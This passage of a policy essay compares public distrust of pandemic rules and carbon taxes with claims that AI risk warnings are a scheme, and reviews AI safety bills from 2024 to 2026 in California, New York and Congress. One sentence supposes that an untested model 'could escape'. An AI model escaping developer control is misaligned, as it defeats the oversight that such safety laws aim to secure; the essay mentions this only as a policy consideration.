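A campaign by the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group with corporate backing, also helped. ALEC promoted a model bill to limit emergency powers, and KFF Health News found that it appeared to have inspired dozens of state bills. An ALEC spokesman said the aim was to restore the balance between governors and legislatures. The campaign resembles the one Sacks alleges, in which donors manufactured public distrust of AI, though the political sides are reversed. The same caution applies here, because a well-funded group can supply the text of a law without having created the anger that makes it popular.

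Most Americans do not seem to have turned against pandemic rules. In a 2024 survey of 1,017 adults, *Americans' support for future pandemic policies* found that majorities would probably support mask requirements, school closures, restaurant closures and vaccine requirements for healthcare workers in a future pandemic. About half would support all four, but roughly 80 percent had worries, including that political or business interests would shape the policies. People may accept rules more readily in a hypothetical pandemic than in a real one, and views differ widely between states. Legislators could pass these laws without a national majority against the rules if they stood to gain from it, and angry voters made that much more likely.

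### How far the comparison with AI holds

Pandemic rules applied to almost everybody, and officials could check on very few people. A law on frontier AI would apply to a small number of companies with lawyers, records and named executives. A voter who thinks AI risk is a scheme could not disobey such a law. The link that Algan and colleagues found between trust in scientists and compliance therefore has little direct relevance to whether a company tests its models.

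AI rules need much less public cooperation than mask rules did, but much more reliable cooperation from each company. Masks still slow a virus when one person in ten refuses to wear one, but if even one developer skips a safety test, its model could escape.

Public distrust could still affect compliance indirectly. Regulators will probably need employees to report violations, as Welsh needed his neighbours to. An engineer who expects politicians to overrule the regulator has less reason to risk her career by reporting her employer. This inference is plausible, but it rests on one county in Indiana.

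The comparison would be closer if anyone could afford to run dangerous models at home. Rules would then have to cover ordinary users or the sale of ordinary computers, and governments would depend on mass compliance, as they did during the pandemic.

Distrust is likely to do more damage before an AI law passes than after it takes effect. Governors and health officials imposed most pandemic restrictions by emergency order, so the rules existed before their opponents could organise. Supporters of an AI law usually have to win a vote first, so opponents can use accusations of bad faith to try to block it. If the law passes, its supporters can at least answer the complaint that unelected officials imposed it.

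An AI safety law may be easier to keep in place in one respect, because few voters would feel its effects. School closures directly affected parents, but hardly anyone would notice that a company had spent a month testing a model. Few people would notice if the law were repealed, either, while the companies would know exactly how much it cost them. Opponents of mask mandates had angry crowds and a model bill. An AI law may draw no crowds, but its opponents may have far more money, and the pandemic suggests that legislators can dismantle rules without the support of most of the public.

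A successful safety law would also leave little evidence that it had been needed. More than 400,000 Americans had died of COVID-19 by January 2021, when many of the bills to weaken health powers were just beginning, yet the Florida legislator still said that apart from people with compromised health, "everybody else was fine". If an AI law prevents a disaster, its defenders won't even have a death toll to cite, and the people who called the warnings a scheme will say they were right.

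Of the powers a government could have over AI, the power to halt a release is the most like a health officer's. An official would have to use it quickly and on uncertain evidence, and the losses to the company and its customers would be visible. If the danger later seemed exaggerated, the official would face much the same complaints as the CDC did over masks. A standing duty to test models and publish the results would cause less resentment, but it would not stop a dangerous model from reaching the public.

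## Climate change: conspiracy beliefs and the fate of carbon policies

Opponents of pandemic rules turned public anger into law within about two years, while opponents of climate policy have been at work for more than thirty. For much of that time, some of them have claimed that climate scientists invent or exaggerate the danger to win grants or give governments more power. People now make similar claims about AI warnings. Meanwhile, governments have passed carbon taxes, which charge for the greenhouse gases that fuels give off, and some have had to repeal them.

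### Do conspiracy theorists reject climate science?

In 2016, three psychologists at the University of Queensland surveyed 5,323 people in 25 countries and territories to test whether conspiracy mentality, a general tendency to explain events by secret plots, leads people to doubt climate change. If it does, conspiracy theorists should be more sceptical about climate change in most countries. The psychologists measured conspiracy mentality by asking about four theories, concerning John F. Kennedy's assassination, Princess Diana's death, the 9/11 attacks and a "New World Order". They left out theories about science so that the measure would not simply pick up distrust of scientists.

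In the United States, people who believed these theories were more likely to doubt that humans cause climate change (a correlation of 0.22). Singapore was the only other country with a clear positive correlation, and the average across all the countries was −0.02, statistically indistinguishable from zero. In Canada and Mexico, believers were slightly less sceptical than other people. With only about 160 usable answers per country, though, a few such results could be due to chance.

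Even the American link was modest, accounting for about 5 percent of the variation in scepticism. Being on the right was more strongly linked to doubting climate change, with a correlation of 0.44 in the United States and 0.09 on average.

The link may be weak partly because conspiracy theorists disagree about who is plotting. Psychologists at the University of Kent distinguish theories that somebody is exaggerating climate change, which are more common on the right, from theories that somebody is suppressing the evidence for it, which are more common on the left. People who generally believe in conspiracies are more likely to believe either kind. AI could divide suspicious people in the same way, with some concluding that the companies invented the danger and others that they are hiding how bad it is.

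The Queensland psychologists think that much of the American pattern came from politicians, think tanks and companies that encouraged people to doubt the science. They contrast it with CFCs, chemicals once common in spray cans. In 1976 the National Academy of Sciences reported that CFCs were depleting the ozone layer, and by 1978 the United States had moved to ban them in aerosols. The chemical industry tried to cast doubt on the science, but substitutes were on the way, politicians of both parties supported action, and no popular movement of ozone sceptics appeared. By contrast, only a minority of the 17 Republicans who ran for president in 2016 had publicly endorsed the scientific consensus on climate change.

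The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Right-wing views were more strongly linked to climate scepticism in countries with high emissions per person, where companies and workers have more to lose. The link between conspiracy beliefs and scepticism followed the same pattern, but the pattern was not statistically significant. A survey from a single year also can't show whether leaders persuaded their voters or followed them. Still, conspiracy mentality alone doesn't seem to be enough to make people reject climate science, because it didn't do so in Sweden and Mexico.

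The number of Americans who believe in conspiracies is therefore a poor predictor of how many will dismiss AI warnings. Whether one party adopts the accusation probably matters more. Neither had clearly done so by late 2026, but liberals had already become more worried than conservatives that AI could end humanity.

### The leaked emails of 2009

In November 2009 somebody broke into a server at the University of East Anglia and posted more than a thousand emails between climate scientists. In one of them Phil Jones, who directed the university's Climatic Research Unit, mentioned a "trick" to "hide the decline". Critics read this as a confession of fraud, and for several months people who accused climate scientists of a plot seemed to have proof. The decline was in temperatures estimated from some tree rings, not in temperatures measured by thermometers. Official reviews later cleared Jones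 and his American colleague Michael Mann.

*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2012) compared national surveys of Americans taken before and after the leak.

| Share of Americans who | Autumn 2008 | New Year 2010 | May 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought global warming was happening | 71% | 57% | 64% |
| Thought humans were the main cause | 57% | 47% | 47% |
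| Were somewhat or very worried | 63% | 50% | 52% |
| Trusted scientists on the subject | 83% | 74% | 76% |

The leaked emails can't explain all of the fall in belief. By New Year 2010, only 29 percent of Americans had heard of them, and about a quarter had followed the story at all. Just over half of those who had followed it, or about 13 percent of the public, said it had lowered their trust in climate scientists. In other polls, belief had already fallen months before the leak. Unemployment had risen from 6.6 to 10 percent, and newspapers were writing much less about the climate than in 2007.

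The loss of trust was also very uneven. Among people who followed the story, 80 percent of conservatives said they trusted climate scientists less because of it, compared with 9 percent of liberals. The best single predictor of lost trust was individualism, an outlook that includes a dislike of government interference. These answers probably overstate the effect of the emails, since someone who had never trusted climate scientists could easily say the emails had lowered her trust.

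How long the damage lasted is less clear. By May 2011 trust had risen by only two points, which could be sampling error. Google searches for "global warming hoax" jumped after the leak but soon fell back to their earlier level, according to the University of Oxford. William Anderegg, one of the researchers who studied the searches, said it was "just not true" that the episode had permanently damaged public trust (Princeton University's *Public interest in climate change unshaken by scandal, but unstirred by science* (2014)). Search data can't establish that, because somebody who searches for a hoax may be looking for proof of it or for a rebuttal, as Carbon Brief points out. The surveys are better evidence, and they suggest that the scandal did not destroy trust in climate scientists, but not that all of the lost trust came back.

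A brief scandal can do lasting harm if it comes at the wrong time. The House of Representatives passed a climate bill in June 2009. The emails appeared while the bill was stuck in the Senate, weeks before a summit in Copenhagen that failed to produce a binding treaty. The bill was already in trouble because of the recession and the fight over health care, so nobody can say that the leak caused it to fail. But the leak gave an excuse to senators who wanted to delay.

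A similar leak from an AI company might reduce trust less, because the public already has little trust in the leaders of these companies. A leak from independent AI scientists would be closer to the 2009 leak of climate scientists' emails and could do more damage.

### What goes with support for climate rules

A law can fail even when most people accept the danger it addresses. A 2022 meta-analysis pooled 89 datasets from earlier studies, covering 119,465 people in 33 countries, to find which beliefs and characteristics are associated with support for climate taxes and laws.

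| People support the policy more if they | Correlation with support |
|---|---|
| Think it is fair | 0.65 |
| Think it will work | 0.54 |
| Are concerned about climate change | 0.48 |
| See climate change as a risk to themselves or society | 0.31 |
| See climate change as a serious problem | 0.29 |
| Value equality, peace and nature | 0.26 |
| Believe that humans cause climate change | 0.23 |
| Trust other people or institutions | 0.23 |
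| Are on the left | 0.18 |
| Know more about climate change | 0.14 |
| Have more education | 0.13 |
| Care less about wealth and power | 0.09 |
| Are younger | 0.07 |
| Have a higher income | 0.04 |
| Are of a particular sex | 0.02 (not significant) |

Fairness here mostly means a fair distribution of costs and benefits across society, which had a correlation of 0.73 with support. The correlation was much weaker (0.17) for whether people thought a policy was fair to them personally. These correlations don't show that seeing a policy as fair or effective leads people to support it, since people who already like a policy will tend to call it both. Almost two-thirds of the datasets came from Europe.

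Trust may also matter more than its place in the table suggests. A person who distrusts the government has reason to think that its tax won't work or it will spend the money badly, so her distrust may show up as doubts about effectiveness and fairness. This would help reconcile the table with a review by the sociologist Malcolm Fairbrother, summarised by the research network CSSN, which attributes opposition to carbon taxes largely to political distrust. The meta-analysis also found a much stronger link with trust in the institutions that carry out policy, such as courts and the civil service (0.43), than with trust in parties and governments (0.21).

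If AI is similar, the claim that AI companies are writing the rules to suit themselves should do more harm than the claim that they invented the danger. It challenges the fairness and effectiveness of the law, which were most closely linked to support for climate policy, while the claim of an invented danger challenges belief in the problem. The difference may be smaller in North America, where belief in climate change correlated at 0.61 with support.

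### France: a tax that most people would have gained from

French drivers and households began paying a carbon tax in 2014. It rose from €7 to €44.60 per tonne of carbon dioxide by 2018, and the government planned to nearly double it by 2022. In November 2018 hundreds of thousands of protesters in yellow safety vests blocked roundabouts and marched through Paris, and the government froze the tax.

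Economists' remedy for such protests was to return the money in equal shares. Poor households spend a larger part of their income on fuel than rich ones, but they usually buy less of it, so most would receive more than they paid. Douenne and Fabre (2020), in *Yellow Vests, Carbon Tax Aversion, and Biased Beliefs*, asked 3,002 French adults about this idea in early 2019. The carbon tax would rise by €50 per tonne, adding about 11 cents to a litre of petrol, and every adult would get €110 a year. A couple would have to buy 2,000 litres of petrol a year before the extra tax on it equalled their €220, though they would also pay more for heating.

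Douenne and Fabre estimated from official data on household budgets that 70 percent of households would gain, but only 14 percent of respondents expected to. Only 17 percent thought the tax would be effective against pollution and climate change, and 10 percent approved of it.

Telling people the facts did not help much. Respondents in one part of the survey saw an estimate of whether their own household would gain or lose, and were told that such estimates were right five times out of six. The estimate persuaded only 12 percent of those who would gain but had expected to lose. Respondents were more likely to believe an estimate that they would lose than one that they would gain, especially if they already opposed the tax or sympathised with the protesters.

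Those who did change their minds about the money often changed their minds about the tax too. To measure this, Douenne and Fabre offered a version that paid only poorer households, and set the income limit at random. Someone with a higher income than 35 percent of the population would get the payment if the limit was 40 percent, but not if it was 30 percent. Being eligible made people somewhat more likely to accept the tax, but many eligible people still expected to lose. The economists therefore compared the rise in acceptance with the rise in the number of people who no longer expected to lose. If eligibility reassured 14 people in a hundred, for example, and seven more accepted the tax, then half of those reassured would have been won over. The actual estimate was similar, with people who stopped expecting to lose becoming about 50 percentage points more likely to accept the tax. Becoming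 convinced that the tax would cut emissions added about 40 points.

The French may not have been irrational. The published version, *Yellow vests, pessimistic beliefs, and carbon tax aversion* (2022), lists distrust and uncertainty as possible explanations for their beliefs, alongside motivated reasoning (believing what suits one's existing opinion). The government had put most of the growing revenue from the existing tax into its general budget, so people had reason to doubt that it would send them €110 every year. Without that payment, they would lose money.

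### Canada and Switzerland: rebates that people did not notice

Canada and Switzerland had already tried returning carbon tax revenue. In 2019, Canada's federal government introduced a fuel charge in provinces without an adequate carbon-pricing scheme of their own and gave households a rebate through their tax returns. Official estimates suggested that 80 percent of households would get back more than they paid. Four political scientists working in the United States, Canada and Switzerland surveyed the same Canadians up to five times between February 2019 and May 2020.

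The rebates hardly changed public opinion. Support in Ontario ended within two points of where it started, and in Saskatchewan it rose five points, to only 32 percent. Just after the payments went out, 55 percent of people in Ontario and 75 percent in Saskatchewan knew they had received a rebate. On average, people in Saskatchewan guessed they had received Can$268, when the true figure was Can$444.

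To test whether correct information would help, researchers showed half of 605 people in the two provinces a mock-up of their own tax return with the correct rebate on it. These people did not become more supportive of the carbon charge, and they became less likely to think that the rebate covered their costs. This drop was concentrated among Conservative voters. The researchers did not establish why this small backfire happened. Perhaps the sum looked disappointing, or the reminder made people think about what they paid.

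Swiss residents have received a carbon rebate for much longer, as a discount on their health insurance, but in 2019 only 12 percent knew that the revenue went back to the public. In a similar experiment there, learning about the discount did raise support for the existing tax, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. It did not raise support for a higher tax, and in June 2021 Swiss voters narrowly rejected one.

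### How Canada's consumer charge ended

Canada's carbon charge passed early tests of feasibility when Parliament enacted it, fuel suppliers paid it, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 2021, but it was later defeated politically. *Backlash Against Carbon Pricing in Australia and Canada* (Logg-Scarvell, 2025) describes how Conservative leaders campaigned to "axe the tax" as living costs rose, and how provincial premiers joined them. More than 300 economists signed an open letter defending the charge (iNFOnews, *Is carbon pricing a politically feasible climate policy?*), but no grassroots movement formed to support it.

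Opponents also had a better argument than the rebate figures suggest. The parliamentary budget officer, Yves Giroux, agreed that the vast majority of households received more than they paid directly, but found that wider economic effects cancelled out the gain for most of them, Global News reports. His office had to correct earlier estimates that wrongly included the effects of a separate charge on industry, but the correction did not change his main finding, according to its *PBO releases updated distributional analysis of the federal fuel charge* (2024). The government could therefore tell a voter that she was better off while the budget officer told her that she probably wasn't, and both could be right.

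The Liberal Party, which had created the consumer carbon charge, also ended it. Mark Carney succeeded Justin Trudeau as Liberal leader and scrapped the charge as his first move after taking office as prime minister on 14 March 2025 (MoneySense's *Why Canada is ending the consumer price on carbon* (2025)). The charge stopped on 1 April. Families received a last rebate that month, worth up to Can$456 for a family of four before a rural supplement (Government of Canada's *Removing the consumer carbon price, effective April 1, 2025* (2025)).

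The charge on industry survived. Logg-Scarvell attributes this to the decision to keep the two charges separate, which gave large companies less reason to join a campaign about petrol and groceries. Many came to accept the industrial scheme and even argued for keeping it, because they wanted predictable rules. The scheme's design may also have been less ambitious as a result.

Australia's experience was similar. Tony Abbott made a "blood oath" to abolish the carbon price that began in 2012, and his government repealed it after he won the 2013 election. A less publicized scheme that set limits for large emitters was barely used for years, until a Labor government strengthened it after 2022.

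Requiring frontier developers to test their models looks much more like the industrial carbon charge than a tax on petrol. A long halt to AI development could be closer to the consumer charge. Its supporters couldn't rely on compensation to save it, because people may not notice the payment or believe that it will continue.

### Oil companies and AI companies

Fossil fuel companies spent decades casting doubt on the danger of their products. By the early 1980s, Exxon's scientists were accurately forecasting global warming, while the company publicly stressed how uncertain the science was. People who distrusted oil companies therefore had a reason to take climate scientists more seriously. Some AI companies, by contrast, warn that their product could kill everyone, so people who distrust the industry have a reason to doubt the warning.

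Suppose a listener who has heard only independent scientists puts the chance of serious harm at 50 percent for both climate change and AI. An oil company she trusted might persuade her to lower the climate estimate to 30 percent, and an AI company she trusted might persuade her to raise the AI estimate to 70. If she trusts neither company, both estimates stay at 50. Her distrust leaves her more worried about the climate and less worried about AI than trust would have, although it gives her no evidence about either danger.

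The accusation against AI companies is also easier to believe. People who called climate change a hoax had to explain why thousands of scientists would lie for research grants when the oil companies, which had far more money at stake, were on the sceptics' side. People who call AI risk a hoax can point to a company that went public two months after its chief executive's warning, though they find it harder to explain why scientists who don't work for AI companies also warn of the risk.

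But the contrast holds for only part of the AI industry. Like the oil companies, Zuckerberg, Huang, LeCun and the investor Andreessen play down the danger of something they have money in. Some AI companies and investors have also spent heavily to oppose regulation. People who discount Amodei's warning because of his shares should discount Huang's reassurance for the same reason, which should leave them more worried. Campaigners could use this argument more, particularly with populist audiences, although nobody seems to have tested whether it persuades them.

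Exxon eventually accepted that climate change was a serious risk and endorsed a carbon tax. In 2021 Greenpeace released secretly filmed footage of an Exxon lobbyist saying that such a tax was not going to happen and that supporting it gave the company a talking point. Exxon's chief executive said the remarks did not represent the company's position. An AI company could similarly call for an international agreement it expects will never be reached, while opposing a modest bill that might pass.

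## AI bills from 2024 to 2026: what stopped them and what passed

Since 2024, AI companies have had several modest bills to support or oppose. California and New York have passed safety laws for frontier developers, California's governor has vetoed a stricter bill, and Congress has passed nothing comparable. In most of the debates over these bills, someone called the warnings about AI risk a scheme, but that doesn't show that the accusation changed any of the outcomes.

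### California: one veto and one law

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent the model from causing mass deaths, or at least $500 million of damage through something like a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. California's attorney general could have sued developers that broke the rules.

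Several opponents had already accused the people behind such bills of bad faith. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor, had said in 2023 that some large companies were stoking fear of extinction to avoid competing with open models. LeCun blamed a few think tanks for spreading an illusion. Critics had a more specific complaint about Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the one-sentence letter on extinction. The center's political arm co-sponsored the bill, and Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that could have gained business from mandatory audits. The suspicion was warranted, and he gave up his stake in July 2024 in response. The bill's main opponents kept opposing it, so the stake was probably not their main objection.

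OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed this bill, so the charge of regulatory capture was a poor fit. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned a rival developer, supported the bill.

Some opponents also misdescribed the bill. The startup investor Y Combinator and several venture capitalists warned that AI developers could go to jail. An early version required developers to certify certain facts under penalty of perjury, as many official forms do. A developer could have been prosecuted for deliberately lying to the state, but not because a model did something unexpected. Legislators removed the criminal penalty in August and passed the bill comfortably. A founder would probably have found this false claim about the law's effects more alarming than any theory about Hendrycks's motives.

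Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He did not dismiss the danger, and wrote in his veto message that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings. He wrote that smaller models might be just as dangerous and that the law could give the public a "false sense of security".

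Governors write veto messages for the public, and Newsom had other reasons to hesitate. He mentioned in his message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he had publicly worried about a chilling effect on open-source developers. Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress had opposed the bill. One of them, Zoe Lofgren, objected that it focused on hypothetical existential risks and neglected proven harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. Her objection is the distraction argument without the accusation of bad faith, and Newsom's point about high-risk settings resembles it. If any version of that argument influenced him, it was probably this mild one.

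Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which Wiener had also written. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law protects employees who report dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. But the law does not require developers to prevent a disaster or pass a test, and legislators dropped a plan for outside audits.

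Newsom said that SB 53 protected the public while letting the industry grow. After vetoing SB 1047, he had asked a group of experts for advice. One of the group's three leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had opposed SB 1047. The group recommended more transparency. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI wanted California to accept compliance with European or federal arrangements instead, and industry associations opposed the bill. Sacks did not accuse Anthropic of fear-mongering until two weeks after the signing.

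California's SB 1047 and SB 53 are the best test here of how much the accusation mattered. They had the same author and went to the same governor, and the accusation was circulating both times. They differed most in what they required. The comparison is imperfect because AI had improved by the time of SB 53 and Newsom had an expert report to point to. But SB 53 still became law, which suggests that the accusation alone was not enough to stop a safety bill in California.

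### New York: the RAISE Act and the campaign against Alex Bores

New York similarly weakened its bill within a single year. Alex Bores, a Democratic assemblyman and former computer engineer, sponsored the RAISE Act with state senator Andrew Gounardes. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 forbade developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it that December. The changes removed the ban on risky releases, cut the top fine for a first violation to $1 million, and brought the text much closer to California's. Hochul said that the two states were setting a common standard while the federal government lagged behind.

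The remaining provisions mainly require disclosure. Large developers must report on their safeguards against catastrophes that could injure more than 50 people, such as an AI engineering a new virus, and must tell the state about serious incidents within 72 hours. The law takes effect in January 2027.

The best-funded opponent was Leading the Future, a political committee formed in 2025. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. The committee says it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that the committee opposed Bores's original bill and accepted the weaker one. It still spent $7.6 million against him when he ran for Congress in Manhattan in 2026.

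Groups partly funded by Anthropic then spent more than $10 million to help Bores, and Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, pledged about $3.5 million. This gave Leading the Future a new version of the accusation. Its co-leader, Josh Vlasto, said Anthropic and its investors were spending millions to send Bores to Congress, and the committee called him the only candidate who was bought and paid for. Bores's opponents in the Democratic primary repeated the accusation, and one of them, Jack Schlossberg, told him, "You're in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic."

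Anthropic gave money to Public First, one of the groups that backed Bores, but that doesn't show the company bought his opinions. He had written his bill before the money arrived, and his supporters stepped in after Leading the Future had attacked him. Brad Carson, the former congressman who runs Public First, told Brown and colleagues that the group had raised $30 million from nonprofits before Anthropic gave it $20 million. Voters could still reasonably dislike a campaign in which AI investors paid for so many of the ads on both sides.

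Bores lost the primary on 23 June to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher (Strauss, 2026, *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat*). Lasher had supported the RAISE Act, so the result was not a defeat for AI regulation. A week earlier, Carson had said, "We win either way." The result also doesn't show that the charge of being Anthropic's candidate worked, since Bores might have lost even if AI had not been an issue in the race.

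Bores warned that the spending would deter other state legislators and members of Congress from regulating AI. A legislator in a poorer or more conservative district might well conclude that writing an AI bill will bring millions of dollars in attack ads, and that accepting help from the other side will make her look like a company's candidate. One primary is too little evidence to tell how many legislators think this way.

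### Attempts to override the states

The industry's opponents in Congress have done better at protecting state laws than at passing federal ones. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws, as a small part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. Senators tried to save the moratorium by tying it to federal money, and then by shortening it to five years. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, helped negotiate the shorter version but then abandoned it, saying it did not do enough to protect children and artists. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

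That vote makes the opposition look bigger than it was. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's chief advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it after the deal collapsed. But distrust of technology companies was a major reason for the collapse, particularly on the right, where populists such as Steve Bannon saw the moratorium as a gift to Silicon Valley. Many Republican governors and state attorneys general also wanted to keep their powers.

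Republican leaders tried to attach pre-emption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill late in 2025 and failed again. On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

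Sacks's story about Anthropic and the states gave supporters of pre-emption another argument, but the official case rested more on the burden of complying with 50 sets of rules and the need to stay ahead of China. Legislators could accept both of those arguments without believing Sacks's story. Those who rejected the moratorium mostly did so because they distrusted the companies that would benefit from it.

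Later proposals offered safety rules in exchange for pre-emption of state laws. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would block state laws on AI development for three years. It would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labor unions and consumer advocates also objected. An AI safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

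So some of the draft's critics took the danger more seriously than its authors did, and opponents could stop it without calling the warnings a scheme. The same bargain returned in September, when Senate negotiators discussed a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, citing Reuters).

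### September 2026: the companies ask for rules

In September 2026 the accusation was tested more directly when company leaders publicly asked for government oversight within days of each other. Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace on September 12, and Musk and Altman agreed almost immediately. Altman said the companies would need the government's help with international coordination.

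Sacks replied that the companies should slow down without asking for anything. A company that did so would earn goodwill for the next conversation, he wrote, but if the companies did not, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" or perhaps an "election-season psyop" (quoted in Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*). Vice-President JD Vance similarly told anyone building Frankenstein to stop, not to come to the government for regulation.

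Sacks's challenge is a poor test of sincerity. A company that invented the danger would keep going, but so might one that sincerely fears the technology and expects its rivals to overtake it. The companies' staff had described this dilemma in July. The challenge works better against the request for an antitrust waiver. Antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to produce less, so someone can worry about letting the largest AI companies do so without believing in a plot. On 21 September a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally making such an agreement, possibly harming their paying subscribers (Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)).

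Sacks was open to some rules. In a Bloomberg interview summarised by the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), he said that the companies seemed to be bargaining over safety when making their products safe was a basic duty. He agreed with Lina Khan, a former Federal Trade Commission head and noted critic of monopolies, that AI companies should be liable for unsafe models. He also called transparency and auditing standards a good idea if the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies, which would go further than SB 53 requires.

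Trump went further than Sacks. On Sunday, in Ireland, he acknowledged that AI needed some regulation but gave no details and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces", according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). On Monday he wrote that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX" and that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, which only China was happy about. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports that he compared the warnings to those about climate change, which he also called a hoax. He added that AI needed no guardrail except a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

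President Trump's conspiracy framing contradicted the version that Sacks preferred. Sacks said the companies wanted regulation because it would help them, while Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". If Trump was right about the effect, the companies either were not seeking regulatory capture or had misjudged how to achieve it. The two men agreed only that Washington should not do what the companies asked.

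Congress was more divided over AI regulation than hostile to it. The Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, repeated Sacks's point that the companies could slow themselves down. But he also said he would recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution", and he proposed a summit of Trump, congressional leaders and the companies. Democrats agreed that action was urgent but had no common policy. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) lists ideas ranging from a select committee to a ban on superintelligence, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, with prison terms of up to 20 years. Senators John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, wanted companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them.

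Some Republicans took the risk seriously. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally and the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, said that Amodei's warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development". The accusation did not stop the warning from persuading at least one Republican running in a swing state. Josh Hawley, a Missouri senator, was already investigating existential risk.

Congress passed no safety law that month. On 29 September Trump announced an agreement that left AI companies to regulate themselves, with outside assessments. Even the White House did not act entirely on the president's posts, since a government that regarded the danger purely as a hoax would have had little reason to include those assessments.

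### After the midterms: distrust as a reason for stricter rules

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control on 3 January 2027. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, report that more than half of voters in NBC exit polls called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Yet Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, observes that AI was rarely the headline issue in the campaign. Both can be true because a voter can name several major factors and the poll question combined AI with data centers.

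The new majority has many suspicions of its own, and most of them lead it towards tighter regulation. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland made AI central to his campaign to replace Chuck Schumer as the Democrats' leader in the Senate. *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer* (Popli, 2026) describes his proposals for mandatory safeguards, liability for developers, and changes to Senate procedure so that powerful corporate interests can't stall a bill indefinitely. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) quotes his demand that the American people, "not a small handful of tech leaders", should decide how AI develops. His plan would also require independent evaluation of the leading companies.

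Van Hollen was answering Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado, who had asked both candidates for a plan they could begin on their first day. In his letter, published on 19 November (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026), Hickenlooper asked for outside evaluation and clear rules to hold AI companies accountable, and suggested that Congress consider banning recursive self-improvement. He also wanted to promote competition and open-source innovation, which people who warn of regulatory capture say safety laws would destroy.

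Hickok and Rotenberg, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, argue that Schumer made a serious mistake in 2023, when he led the Senate, by holding much of its work on AI behind closed doors. They had objected that June to his plans for off-the-record meetings. Their concern applies even if the executives who attended such meetings were honest about the danger, because a company can tell senators the truth about a risk and still shape the remedy in its own favour. The public can't check for that without hearing the conversation.

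Control of both chambers will also give Democrats the power to subpoena witnesses. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) includes a tracker with a category for ties between the White House and the industry. Investigations could strengthen the case for regulation by exposing companies that mislead the public. They could also reveal that a company helped draft a safety bill, which would give the bill's opponents more evidence of regulatory capture.

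Van Hollen and Sacks both support liability and see value in audits by people who don't depend on the companies. They disagree about whether government may act before any harm occurs, and probably about who counts as independent, given Sacks's doubts about METR. By early December there was still no federal safety law, and the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) reported that the incoming majority thought AI's rapid growth demanded action.

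### Money, China, party and a crowded agenda

Industry lobbying explains some of these outcomes better than the accusation does, especially the weakening of bills that later passed. In New York, the final law lost the duty that companies had most reason to fear, and Leading the Future accepted the rest. California dropped mandatory audits. Defeats are harder to attribute to money, because AI companies and investors have funded both sides. Bores lost even though the groups supporting him reported spending more than Leading the Future.

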